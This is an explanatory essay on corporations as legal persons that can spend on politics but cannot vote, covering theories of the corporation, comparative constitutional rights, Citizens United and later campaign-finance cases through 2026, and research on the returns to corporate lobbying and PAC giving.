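# Corporations as legal persons with political influence but no vote, and what they show about AI

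## What a legal person is, and how that differs from being a member of the demos

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from the humans who own it, run it and work for it. Corporations have many of the rights that humans have, such as the rights to own land, sign contracts and go to court. In many countries they also take part in politics by lobbying or paying for campaigns, but they can vote in very few places. People who ask what legal status AI systems should have often start from this arrangement, because the corporation is the most familiar legal person that is not human.

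Hobby Lobby, an American chain of craft shops, is one such corporation. When its best-known lawsuit reached the Supreme Court, the company had 500 shops and more than 13,000 employees, and was owned by five members of one family, the Greens. The company can own stock, sign leases, sue a supplier and hire a lobbyist, all in its own name. If it breaks the law, a court can fine it, and the fine comes out of the company's money, not the family's. It can also bring a claim about religion. Oliver (2022), in *What Fundamental Rights, if any, should Companies Enjoy?*, recounts how the Greens' beliefs led the company to object to four of the twenty approved methods of contraception, and how the Court let it leave those four out of its employees' health cover. But American companies have no right to vote or run for office, as Oliver notes, whereas the five Greens can do both.

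### Persons, subjects and members

A legal person is anything the law treats as having rights and duties in its own name. Lawyers call human beings natural persons to distinguish them from other legal persons, such as companies, universities and states. The demos (Greek for "people") is the body of members who have the right to take part in a democracy's decisions, above all by voting.

Legal persons and members of the demos are overlapping but different groups. A newborn is a legal person, since it can inherit a house and a guardian can sue in its name, but it cannot vote. A foreigner who has lived in a country for ten years can own property there and must pay its taxes, but in most countries still cannot vote in national elections. Many legal persons therefore lack a vote, so this alone does not make the corporation's position puzzling.

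The law deals with many things that are not legal persons. If a statute forbids anyone to fell a forest, the duty falls on the logger, who is a legal subject because he can have duties or claims under the law. The forest is an object of the law, because the rule concerns it but gives it neither. Legislatures can turn an object into a subject, as New Zealand did in 2017 when it gave the Whanganui River legal standing. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) places the river in a long line of such grants, from Roman towns to trusts and companies, and argues that lawmakers made them for practical reasons of governance rather than to recognize moral worth.

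If personhood is a practical tool, it need not include the same rights and duties for every person. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) compares it to ownership, which lawyers often describe as a bundle of separate rights and duties. Kurki objects to the more traditional division of the world into persons, who hold or can hold rights or duties, and things, which cannot, because many historical cases fit neither category. The law treated slaves as things in most matters, yet held them liable for their crimes. Medieval outlaws lost their rights, but nobody could own them. In an early corporate example, Pope Innocent IV declared monasteries to be fictional persons because monks could not own property and monasteries needed to. As fictional persons, monasteries could hold assets, but nobody could excommunicate them.

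Kurki divides the bundle into a passive and an active part. The passive part, which even a baby has, consists of protection of life, liberty and body, the capacity to own property, freedom from being property, and standing in court. The active part consists of the power to manage these rights without a guardian, for example by making contracts, and responsibility under criminal and civil law. A corporation fits the active part well, because it makes contracts through its officers and is liable for its wrongs, but it fits the passive part less well, because it has no body to protect. The vote is a further right that belongs to neither part, so it needs a separate justification.

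### Three theories of the corporation

Lawyers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what a corporation is, and each of the main answers suggests a different set of political rights for it.

Concession theory, which some writers call the grant or fiction theory, treats the corporation as a creation of the state. Its classic statement comes from the Supreme Court's 1819 *Dartmouth College* decision, which Chesterman (2026) quotes in *From Slaves to Synths?*: a corporation is an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". A corporation therefore has only the powers the state has granted. A legislature could let companies trade without letting them campaign, and could attach conditions to their permission to trade. Padfield, in *Rehabilitating Concession Theory*, wants to preserve the theory for this reason, arguing that both of its rivals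 defer to private arrangements over government regulation. Concession theory gives a corporation no grounds to demand the vote, but it doesn't prevent a state from granting it.

Association theory holds that a corporation's rights are really those of the individuals who join together to form it. If each member may speak about politics, then presumably they may pool their money and speak together, so the theory tends to give corporations broad rights. Oliver finds it behind the *Hobby Lobby* judgment, in which the company served as a vehicle for the Green family and its beliefs, and thinks the approach deeply flawed. The theory is most believable in a case like that one, with five relatives who agree. In a large listed company, the shareholders change daily, may agree about nothing except wanting a return, and do not make the decisions. Macey and Strine (2020) reject the theory for all corporations,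 because the purpose of incorporating is to create something whose rights and obligations are distinct from those of its founders. Investors who rely on that separation to avoid the company's debts cannot easily deny it when they claim a right to speak through the company.

Even if association theory is right about speech, it gives little support for a corporate vote. Kurki imagines a vet, Mary, who sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to keep her practice's debts separate from her own. She now has two legal "masks" and can sign a contract as either, so giving Mary Inc. a vote would give Mary a second vote.

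According to real-entity theory, a corporation is an agent in its own right, distinct from both its members and the state's grant. Philosophers who defend similar views describe group agents, which are organisations whose procedures let them form judgements and act on them as a unit. A board's decision can be a compromise that no director would have chosen alone, and it can bind the firm long after every director who made it has left. Oliver thinks that only real-entity theory takes legal personality seriously, and points to advantages companies have over humans, including limited liability and the ability to exist indefinitely. Progressive lawyers took up the theory in the late nineteenth century. Chesterman notes that, in its most extreme form, it holds that corporations are moral as well as legal persons.

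Of the three theories, this one best supports the argument for giving a corporation its own vote, because it treats the corporation as an entity distinct from its members. But Kurki points out that one can accept that corporations really exist as collectives and still deny that this entitles them to any constitutional right.

The labels also combine several questions, which Kurki separates using an approach borrowed from the legal scholar David Millon: whether the corporation is separate from its participants, whether state law or private enterprise creates it, and whether company law should serve the public interest or only govern relations between shareholders and managers. Someone who believes the corporation is a real entity and someone who believes it is a collection of people disagree on the first question but may agree on the other two.

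The philosopher John Dewey observed in 1926, in a passage Chesterman cites, that judges and legislators do their work without agreeing on the nature of legal persons, and sometimes without any theory of it. Scholars also disagree about which theories the judges used in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that let American corporations spend freely on elections. Padfield reads the majority as following association theory and the dissent as following concession theory, while Colombo (2012) cites a reading in which both sides took the real-entity view. Because the reasoning is so unsettled, a corporation's actual rights are better learned from the law than deduced from a theory.

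### Which rights corporations hold and lack

Three bodies of law show how the bundle looks in practice. The United States Constitution does not mention corporations, so the Supreme Court has worked out their rights case by case. Article 19(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, expressly extends basic rights to "domestic artificial persons" as far as the nature of each right permits (English text from Constitute's *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*). "Domestic" means that the company has its real seat in Germany, although *Die Grundrechtsberechtigung ausländischer juristischer Personen im Lichte von Europarecht und Völkerrecht* (Becker and Meyer, 2022) shows that European and international law have widened the provision a good deal. A court in Strasbourg hears complaints, including from companies, under the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty opened for signature in 1950.

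| Right | United States | Germany (Basic Law) | European Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Yes | Yes (Article 14) | Yes (Protocol 1, Article 1) |
| Speech | Yes, including spending on elections | Yes (Article 5) | Yes (Article 10) |
| Protection against self-incrimination | No | No | Unsettled |
| Citizenship | No, except to decide which courts may hear a lawsuit | No | The Convention grants citizenship to nobody |
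| Vote | No, apart from a few local elections | No | None recognised |

The first two rows are the least surprising. Oliver argues that a company could not function without property rights, and that free speech would mean little if it protected authors and not the companies that publish them. The first company to win a case at Strasbourg was a newspaper publisher, in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom*. In these cases, much of the benefit of the company's right goes to other people, such as readers, writers and investors.

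A company can also hold a right to a lesser extent than a human does. Oliver finds that the Strasbourg court has nearly always limited companies' rights to what is strictly necessary. It has refused them legal aid, and it expects a company to take expert advice where it would not expect an individual taxpayer to do so. Kurki writes that European human rights doctrine typically does not treat business corporations as holders of human or constitutional rights, but that seems too strong given Oliver's cases. Europe differs from America more in how far companies' rights extend than in whether companies have them.

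Self-incrimination is the most instructive row, because American and German judges reached the same result for different reasons. In *Hale v Henkel* (1906), which arose from an investigation of two tobacco companies, the Supreme Court held that corporations could not refuse to produce evidence against themselves, reasoning that the competition statute at issue would otherwise be nearly unenforceable. It later added that the privilege exists partly to prevent torture, a danger that no company faces. German law ties the privilege to human dignity, which only natural persons have. The European Court of Human Rights had still not decided whether companies have the privilege when *The Directive on the Presumption of Innocence*, an article on a 2016 EU directive, reviewed its judgments, so national courts have had to guess. According to Mondaq's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court Limits Privilege Against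 Self-Incrimination in Antitrust Proceedings*, Switzerland's highest court ruled in March 2021 that companies could invoke the privilege in competition cases, but gave them a weaker version than the one that protects individuals' free will and human dignity.

A corporation can be a legal person without being one of the people, and constitutional texts reflect this by using words other than "person" in their provisions on voting. In the 1880s the Supreme Court accepted that corporations are "persons" whom the Fourteenth Amendment entitles to the equal protection of the laws, but the amendments that protect voting refer to "citizens". In Germany, the extract from the Basic Law in bpb's *Grundrechte* derives all state authority from the people. Article 38, in the English translation from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, gives the vote to anyone who has reached the age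 of eighteen, a test plainly meant for humans even though many companies are older than that. The European Convention obliges its members to hold elections that express the opinion of "the people".

### Two principles for deciding who belongs

These texts specify who belongs to the demos but do not justify that choice, and constitutions once limited membership to men or to property owners. Democratic theorists have two main principles for deciding who ought to belong.

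The all-subjected principle holds that anyone who must obey the law or face punishment should have a say in making it, for example by helping to choose the people who write it.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. That can include people who are not subjects of the state making the decision, such as farmers across the border who live downstream of a planned dam.

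Corporations appear to pass both tests. Hobby Lobby went to court because a health-care statute required the company itself, as an employer, to pay for insurance cover that its owners objected to. Tax, labour and competition law also bind companies, which can be fined for breaking them, and some of these rules apply to hardly anyone else. If being subject to the law earns a say, companies appear to have about as strong a claim as anyone.

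Government decisions can affect corporations as severely as they affect people. Oliver gives the example of Yukos, a Russian oil company whose controlling shareholder, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had opposed President Putin. The authorities gave the company an exorbitant and arbitrary tax bill, committed serious procedural irregularities in prosecuting it for fraud, and destroyed it. Few voters suffer as much from a government decision. The objection that only the human shareholders and employees really lost anything, and not Yukos itself, relies on a view about what kind of thing can have interests, and neither principle includes such a view.

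Both principles contain the word "whoever", and the dispute is over what it covers. It might cover every legal person, only beings that can feel, or only those that can understand a duty and act on it. Corporations clearly qualify under the first reading but not the second, and philosophers still disagree about whether they qualify under the third.

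## Citizens United: how American corporations gained political speech without the vote

The Supreme Court gave American corporations the right to spend money on elections without ever deciding that they belong to the people entitled to govern. It did so in a series of cases that began in 1886 with a dispute over taxing railroad fences.

### From railway fences to referendums

Santa Clara County and the state of California had sued several railway companies for unpaid taxes. The companies' lawyers argued that the equal protection clause of the Fourteenth Amendment covers corporations as persons. According to the report of the case in Reclaim Democracy's *Santa Clara vs Southern Pacific*, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced before the hearing began that the justices did not wish to hear argument on this point, because they all agreed that the clause applied to these corporations. He gave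 no reasons for this view, and his remark is not part of the judgment. Justice John Marshall Harlan's opinion, in the Supreme Court's *Santa Clara Co. v. South. Pac. Railroad*, settled the tax claim on the narrower ground that the assessment should not have included the fences.

Later courts treated Waite's remark as settled law, but it covers only equal protection, which limits how a state may tax or regulate a company. Equal protection does not give the company freedom of speech, let alone a vote. Women were persons under the same amendment in 1886, and most of them could not vote.

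Corporations began to win free-speech cases fifty years later, and the early winners were publishers. The opinions in Justia's *Citizens United v. FEC* trace this history to a newspaper company's victory in 1936. But Congress had already banned corporations from contributing to federal candidates in 1907, and in 1947, over President Truman's veto, it also banned them from making independent expenditures, which are payments for campaign messages that the spender does not arrange with the candidate. In 1976, the Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* that Congress could limit contributions, since a large gift might buy a political favour, but not independent expenditures. Nobody in that case challenged the separate ban on corporate expenditures, so it survived.

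Two years later, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four for a bank that had challenged a Massachusetts law. The law made it a crime for banks and business corporations to spend money on a referendum unless the question materially affected their property or business, and it excluded income tax questions from that exception. The legislature wanted a graduated income tax, which voters had repeatedly rejected after companies campaigned against it. Justice John Paul Stevens joined the majority, although he later wrote the dissent in *Citizens United*.

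In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, Justice Lewis Powell wrote the opinion without asking whether a bank has the same right to speak as a human. *Inside the Bellotti Court*, a study that draws on Powell's papers, argues that he avoided the question by concentrating on the speech instead of the speaker. Powell reasoned that a bank's view of an income tax can help voters decide, and that no state could suppress the same view from a human. The view's worth to the public, he wrote, "does not depend upon the identity of its source". An encyclopedia entry on the case says the rule protects a willing speaker mainly because society benefits from having as much information as possible.

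This listener-based protection explains why a corporation can have free speech but not the privilege against self-incrimination. Free speech also benefits the people who hear it, while the privilege benefits only whoever invokes it.

Powell wrote in a footnote that a corporation's right to speak on public issues did not imply a comparable right to take part in a campaign for public office, where Congress might be able to show a danger of corruption.

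### Austin and the size of the treasury

In 1990, the Court considered corporate spending on candidate campaigns in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce*. The Chamber wanted to pay for a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate from its general funds, which Michigan law made a felony. The Court upheld the law. Justice Thurgood Marshall based his opinion on the "corrosive and distorting effects" of wealth that corporations accumulate through their legal form and that has little to do with public support for their ideas.

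A carmaker might advertise for a candidate who favours tariffs. Its treasury is large because people like its cars, which is no evidence of how many share its view on trade, yet the size of that treasury determines how many advertisements it can buy. Marshall added that state law gives corporations advantages in building up such a treasury, including limited liability and perpetual life. In 2003 the Court relied on *Austin* to uphold the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, a new federal statute that Citizens United later challenged.

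### What the Court decided in 2010

Citizens United is a non-profit corporation that at the time had an annual budget of about $12 million, most of it from individual donors and a small part from businesses. In January 2008 it released *Hillary: The Movie*, a ninety-minute documentary hostile to Hillary Clinton, who was then seeking the Democratic nomination for president. A cable company had offered, for $1.2 million, to make the film available free to viewers on an on-demand channel called "Elections '08".

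Accepting the offer risked prosecution. The 2002 Act made it a felony for a corporation or trade union to use its general funds for a broadcast, cable or satellite message that named a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. An older provision barred corporations from using those funds, in any medium and at any time, to urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate. A corporation could still pay for such messages through a political action committee, or PAC, a separate fund that could accept only voluntary donations from people connected with the corporation, such as shareholders and employees.

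Citizens United at first asked for little more than permission to show its film. The Court ordered a second hearing on whether to overrule *Austin*, and on 21 January 2010 it overruled it by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito. Justice Stevens dissented with Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor. He complained that the majority had "changed the case to give themselves an opportunity to change the law". He argued that the Court could instead have ruled that the statute did not cover on-demand films, or could have exempted non-profits that took only trivial sums from business.

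The decision struck down both bans on independent expenditures, for businesses, unions and non-profits alike. It left in place the ban on direct contributions to candidates, because Citizens United had made none and had not asked the Court to reconsider the rule. Every justice except Thomas also voted to uphold the requirements that spenders identify themselves in their advertisements and report what they spend.

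Kennedy argued against *Austin* that every speaker, including newspapers and rich individuals, uses money from the economy, and that the government may not restrict some people's speech to increase the relative influence of others. If accumulated wealth were a reason to silence a corporation, he reasoned, Congress could also silence large media companies. He added that the ban did not single out great wealth, since it covered millions of corporations, most of them small. Kennedy also rejected the argument, based on concession theory, that a state could demand silence in return for benefits such as limited liability. The sponsors of Montana's Initiative 194 later revived that argument in a different form.

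The remaining argument for restricting corporate spending was that the restriction prevented corruption. Kennedy confined corruption to the exchange of money for political favours. An independent expenditure is by definition not arranged with the candidate, so he concluded that it does not corrupt, even if it earns the company influence or access. Stevens thought this definition far too narrow. He wrote that selling access differs from selling a vote only in degree, and cited a trial judge's findings that corporations and unions routinely told members of Congress about advertisements they had run on the members' behalf.

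### Two arguments that do without membership

Kennedy's opinion defends corporate speech with two arguments that are easily confused. The first is Powell's listener argument, which Kennedy extended from referendums to elections for office. It holds that voters need information from many sources to decide how to vote, and that the government may not choose those sources for them. The second argument is that a corporation is an association of citizens in a particular legal form. Kennedy wrote that the First Amendment forbids Congress to punish "citizens, or associations of citizens" for political speech.

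Scalia developed the association argument in a separate opinion. He agreed with Stevens that the Bill of Rights sets out the rights of individual men and women, not of trees or polar bears, but he argued that an individual's right to speak includes the right to speak together with others. Nobody thinks Congress could censor the Republican Party on the ground that a party is not an individual American, and Scalia thought the same was true of a business corporation, whose spokesman is a human speaking for other humans.

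Neither argument requires the corporation to belong to the demos. Voters can learn from an anonymous pamphlet or a book by a long-dead economist, and the listener argument protects their access to both without giving the economist any standing in the election. In discussing corruption, Kennedy likewise assumed that a company buys advertisements because other people have the votes. He wrote that its willingness to pay to persuade voters "presupposes that the people have the ultimate influence over elected officials".

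Under the association argument, the members of the demos are the citizens behind the company, who bring their rights with them when they join. In Kurki's example of a one-person company, Mary Inc., Mary may speak about animal welfare through her company because she may already do so as an individual. Likewise, the company needs no vote because Mary already has one.

The old law on PACs exposes a weakness in the association argument. If a corporation's speech is really the speech of its members, then a PAC they choose to fund should express it very well, arguably better than a treasury filled by customers. Yet Kennedy held that the PAC option did not allow corporations to speak at all, because a PAC "is a separate association from the corporation". He also thought PACs were expensive and slow to set up, and noted that fewer than 2,000 of America's millions of corporations had one. Stevens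 answered that corporate and union PACs had raised $840 million in the latest election cycle. Kennedy's objection to the paperwork is reasonable, but his claim about separateness is harder to reconcile with the rest of the opinion, since it treats the corporation as a speaker distinct from its own members, as real-entity theory does. This may be why scholars cannot agree on which theory the majority used.

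In a passage that fits neither argument, Kennedy also wrote that a government that denies some people the right to speak takes from them the means to "establish worth, standing, and respect" for their voice. Members of a despised religious minority have an interest in gaining that respect, but a cable company could have that interest only if it were an agent with a standing of its own to defend, and Kennedy never argued that it was. The listener argument is enough to support the decision without this passage.

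### Stevens on beliefs, membership and the vote

Stevens wrote that corporations make enormous contributions to society but "are not actually members of it", since they cannot vote or run for office, and people who live elsewhere may control them. He later added that they have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". He accepted that their personhood is often a useful legal fiction, but said they do not belong to the "We the People" by whom and for whom the Constitution was established.

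In the text on Justia, Stevens says "no one suggests" that corporate speech falls wholly outside the First Amendment, and he stood by his vote in *Bellotti*. The Massachusetts law in that case was a transparent attempt to help one side of a tax dispute, and it offered no PAC option. The vote was also a referendum, so there was no elected official who might owe a company a favour. Corporations' lack of beliefs mattered to Stevens because it makes restricting their speech less harmful. Free speech exists partly to let people express themselves and develop their minds, and limiting a company's advertising budget does not stop anyone from doing either.

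Stevens asked who is speaking when a business endorses a candidate. Customers and employees usually have no say. Shareholders are far removed from the decision, and managers may not know their politics. The directors make the decision, but the law generally forbids them to spend the company's money for their own ends. Many large companies gave substantial sums to both parties. This suggested to Stevens that they were buying goodwill and that no one's convictions were at stake.

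Philosophers who believe in group agents would dispute the list of things that corporations lack, at least about beliefs. But Stevens wrote in a footnote that his analysis of how corporations differ from humans did not depend on any theory of the corporation, whether as the state's creation or as a web of contracts. That makes it hard to agree with Padfield that the dissent applies concession theory, although Stevens did quote the *Dartmouth College* definition when he described what the founding generation believed.

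Kennedy had written that the government may not restrict political speech because of who the speaker is. Stevens's best-known reply was that, if so, denying corporations the vote might be "a First Amendment problem", since voting is also a way of speaking. He wanted to show that a rule forbidding all distinctions between speakers would have an absurd result.

### Whether the majority can answer

A defender of the majority can say that voting and speaking affect elections differently. An advertisement has an effect only if it changes somebody's mind or gets somebody to the polls, and every voter is free to ignore it, whereas a ballot counts whether or not it persuades anyone. Because ballots are secret, other voters would also learn nothing from a company's vote, so the listener argument for corporate advertising does not support corporate voting.

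Stevens partly foresaw this. In a footnote he admitted that voting is not speech in a pure sense, but said that neither is campaign spending, and that both are "communicative acts aimed at influencing electoral outcomes". This shows only that they share an aim. Addressing a jury and sitting on one can both be attempts to secure an acquittal, but the right to address a jury does not include a right to sit on it.

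According to the association argument, companies don't get a vote because the citizens in them already have one. Those citizens can already speak too, and the company's advertising budget gives them a second voice, but American law requires equality of votes, not of speech. This distinction won't satisfy anyone who thinks that money buys results, since unlimited spending may then undo some of the equality that the ballot is supposed to secure. Stevens used shareholders' ability to speak for themselves to defend limits on company spending, arguing that such limits silence none of them.

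The majority has more trouble defending the general rule that Stevens was attacking. Stevens pointed out that courts allow special limits on the speech of students, prisoners, soldiers, foreigners and government employees. Kennedy replied that such limits let public institutions do their work, as when a school keeps order so that it can teach. One could defend restricting the vote to humans in the same way, because an election cannot take place without a rule about who votes. But Stevens observed that Congress and half the state legislatures had come to believe they could not run elections properly without some limits on corporate spending. Once the majority accepts that an institution's needs can justify treating speakers differently, the dispute is largely about how much harm corporate spending does, and the Court had heard no evidence on this in the case.

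Stevens shows that the majority's rule about speech cannot explain why corporations may not vote, but he does not show that the majority must let them. The most natural explanation is his own premise that only members of the demos are entitled to vote. But he overreaches in suggesting that non-membership also counts heavily against a right to speak. A sixteen-year-old cannot vote but may hand out leaflets and argue for a candidate. The dissent's better arguments concern corruption and shareholders whose money pays for campaigns they oppose, and these would be just as strong if corporations had beliefs.

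### Foreign corporations

Kennedy left open whether the government has a compelling interest in keeping foreign individuals and associations from influencing American elections. The Court did not need to decide, he wrote, because the statute covered every corporation, not only those created abroad or funded mostly by foreign shareholders. The decision left in place a separate law that bans foreign nationals from contributing to or spending on American elections.

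The listener argument cannot justify that ban. If the worth of speech does not depend on its source, an advertisement about offshore drilling from a Norwegian oil company is worth as much to voters in Alaska as one from a Texan company, and the Norwegians may know more about drilling in cold water. Stevens objected that, on that reasoning, the wartime broadcasts of "Tokyo Rose" to American troops would have deserved the same protection as the speech of Allied commanders. He wrote that the majority, by leaving room for a ban on foreign spending, had all but admitted that the speaker's identity matters. Anyone defending such a ban has to argue from membership, claiming that an election belongs to a particular people and that outsiders have no right to take part in it.

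Federal judges soon made the claim openly. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), two foreigners living in the United States on temporary visas argued that *Citizens United* entitled them to spend money on elections. A three-judge court rejected the argument. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in the court's opinion that the country may exclude foreign citizens from the activities of democratic self-government. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2012 without an opinion. *Bluman* treats campaign spending, like voting, as something that members of the political community do, much as Stevens had in his footnote. If that is right for foreigners, defenders of the *Citizens United* majority need to explain why an American corporation, which is not a citizen either, may spend money on elections.

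The association argument gives them an answer, because the people behind an American corporation are usually American citizens. But it also requires somebody to count those citizens. Suppose a company is chartered in Delaware and has its offices in Ohio, and Norwegian investors own 40 per cent of its shares. Under concession theory it is American, because an American state created it. Under association theory it is partly foreign, and a legislature would have to decide how much foreign ownership is too much. Under real-entity theory, the relevant facts are where the company makes its decisions and who controls them. *Bluman* concerned individuals and so did not choose between these tests.

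The same difficulty arises within the United States. Stevens noted that a domestic corporation may also be an outsider in a state election, with a charter from one state and owners in several others. A Montana voter might reasonably regard a New York mining company much as Congress regards a foreign one.

### The law in 2026

The Court has since removed further limits on political money. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) reports that in 2011 the Court ended an Arizona scheme that gave public money to less well-funded candidates, and in 2014 it struck down limits on how much one person could donate in national elections. On 30 June 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, it struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. Kavanaugh, now a justice, wrote for a six-to-three majority, according to the Washington Examiner's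 *Supreme Court opens floodgates to more coordinated campaign spending*.

The reasoning extends Kennedy's. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court now allows restrictions on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official acts, or the appearance of such an exchange. The Court rejected "undue influence", the broader concern that Stevens had defended in 2010. The government also made an argument the Court had relied on in 2001, that a donor who has reached the limit on gifts to a candidate could give a larger sum to the party, which would then spend it as the candidate wished. The majority thought other rules already dealt with this, because money that a donor earmarks for a candidate legally counts as a gift to that candidate, and parties must disclose what they receive. It therefore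 overruled the 2001 decision.

Corporations gained little directly from this decision. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the decision does not change contribution limits for corporate PACs or corporations' ability to give to outside organisations. Covington expects it to shift spending power towards the national parties. That would partly reverse an effect Stevens warned of in 2010, that corporations would gain influence at the parties' expense.

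Federal law now treats citizens, corporations and foreigners as follows.

| | Adult citizen | American corporation | Foreign national (other than a permanent resident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in federal elections | Yes, in most cases | No | No |
| Spend independently for or against a candidate | Yes, without limit | Yes, without limit | No |
| Give to a group that spends independently | Yes | Yes | No |
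| Give to a candidate | Yes, up to a limit | No, except through a PAC | No |

The last row preserves the 1907 ban, which is now the main difference, apart from the vote itself, in how federal election law treats a citizen and an American corporation. The ban is hard to reconcile with the view that only corruption justifies a restriction, since $1,000 from a company seems no more likely to buy a favour than $1,000 from its owner. A better defence is that people can create companies at will. If each company could give up to the individual limit, Mary could set up ten and give eleven times as much as her neighbour. The 2026 decision may have weakened this defence, because it shows the Court will strike down a safeguard against evasion when it thinks other rules are enough.

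## How much corporations influence policy without voting

Economists and political scientists have tried, with mixed results, to measure the effects of corporate money that the justices in *Citizens United* argued about. Corporations influence policy mainly by lobbying officials and paying for election campaigns, but also because governments depend on them to invest. Weak evidence for one kind of influence does not rule out the others, since a company that spends money on a losing candidate may still get the tax rule it wants through a lobbyist.

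### Lobbying

Lobbying means trying to persuade officials directly. A company's lobbyist might give a legislator's staff a cost estimate, suggest wording for an amendment, or explain how a rule would affect a factory in the district. The staff handle dozens of subjects and rarely have time to master one, while a large company can pay someone to follow a single clause of the tax code for years.

OpenSecrets, which compiles American disclosure reports, counted about $4.4 billion of federal lobbying in 2024, including spending by unions, universities and charities as well as companies. The European Union's register asks organisations to report their spending in broad bands, so it gives no exact total. In early 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the register's largest business entries and found that 162 companies and trade associations together spent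 at least €343 million a year. These sums show how much companies value lobbying but don't measure its effect on policy.

The best-known attempt to measure the return on lobbying concerns a tax holiday. In 2004 American companies owed 35 per cent tax on foreign profits only when they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act let them bring it back once at a tax rate of no more than 5.25 per cent. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) calculated the benefit from companies' audited accounts and found that firms lobbying for the holiday saved more than $220 in tax for every dollar they spent on lobbying. In total, 93 firms spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion, according to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%*. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more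 than $2 billion, according to the University of Kansas's announcement of the study, *Tax lobbying provides 22,000 percent return to multinational firms, KU researchers find* (2009).

This average doesn't show what an extra dollar of lobbying would have earned. According to the same announcement, 843 firms used the holiday, so hundreds appear to have got the low rate without paying for the campaign. Companies also choose to lobby when they have the most to gain. Eli Lilly saved so much partly because it had a great deal of money abroad.

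Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to correct for this by using something that affected how much a company spent on politics but not how much foreign profit it could bring home. They chose the ideology of the member of Congress to whom the company had historically given most, reasoning that a conservative ally already favours tax cuts and needs less persuading. For the median company, each additional $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. That is roughly a seventh of the earlier figure, and they designed their method to give an upper bound. The method also assumes that an ally's ideology has no other connection with a company's foreign profits, which is hard to check. Even so, few ordinary investments return close to $32 for each dollar.

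The tax holiday may be unrepresentative, since a study of a law that passed leaves out the campaigns that failed. Mazza himself told The Christian Science Monitor (2009) that nobody knows whether the return is typical, because the benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate. The companies were also lucky in their timing. Chen and colleagues explain that corporate tax relief had little chance in Congress until European tariffs forced it to repeal an illegal export subsidy, which freed about $50 billion. Multinationals then lobbied for the holiday, while exporters with few foreign profits lobbied for a tax deduction on domestic production, and Congress granted both. Lobbyists helped decide who would benefit from an opportunity they had not created. Under the Act, companies were supposed to use the money for investment and jobs in America, but one study that Chen and colleagues cite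 found that 60 to 92 cents of each dollar brought home went to shareholders.

Companies often face organised opponents, which makes lobbying look less effective than it did in 2004. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money was only slightly more likely to win. Policy usually stayed the same, because rich companies often opposed each other and many officials could block any proposal. But a stalemate benefits a company that already likes the law, which it may have successfully lobbied for twenty years earlier.

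### Why companies give so little to candidates

A corporation's PAC may give a federal candidate up to $10,000 in each election cycle. According to *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, by the Public Affairs Council, an association for public affairs professionals, a contribution would have to buy access to the politician, the access would have to change what the politician did, and that would have to change policy in a way that helped the company.

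The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out in 1972 that if gifts bought policy, companies ought to give far more. Candidates spent about $200 million that year, while government decisions worth hundreds of billions were at stake. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same gap a generation later. Defence firms and their employees gave $13.2 million in the 2000 election, a year when the government bought about $134 billion of equipment and services from the industry. Four in ten of the 500 largest American companies had no political action committee (PAC). The legal limit on gifts does not explain why companies gave so little, since only 4 per cent of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were at or near it.

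Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly forty articles on whether PAC money changes how members of Congress vote. In about three-quarters of the tests, the money had no statistically significant effect or was associated with less support for the donor's position. They then analyzed the scores, out of 100, that the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most two points, whereas replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than thirty. When they compared each member's scores only with the same member's scores in other years, the effect of the money disappeared. This suggests that corporate PACs mostly give to politicians who already agree with them.

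Industry contributions may have bought at least one policy, the sugar subsidy. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite a study that attributes the subsidy to $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985. If the study is right, those contributions brought producers more than $5 billion over five years. Ansolabehere and colleagues doubt that such bargains are common, because other companies would rush to copy them. They think most donors give for the same reasons that people support a charity or volunteer for a party. The average individual donor in 2000 gave about $115, which was probably too little to buy a favour.

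That explanation fits individuals better than companies, which don't give out of enthusiasm for a candidate. A company may give little because lobbying works better, or because a small gift is enough to get a meeting. Favours are also more likely to be found in committee work than in recorded votes on the House floor. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman reported in 1990 that contributions were associated with greater effort by sympathetic members in committee, where much of a bill's detail is settled before other members or the public pay attention.

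Another way to look for favours is to watch share prices, which should rise if investors expect a company's political allies to help it. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies that had given to the narrow winner of an election with those that had given to the narrow loser. Luck largely decides very close races, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they report that firms do not, on average, benefit when a candidate they funded wins. Spenkuch gave Kellogg Insight (2017) an example of the problem this method addresses. Energy firms gave to Donald Trump's campaign and he later helped them, but he had favoured the industry from the start, so he might have done the same without their money.

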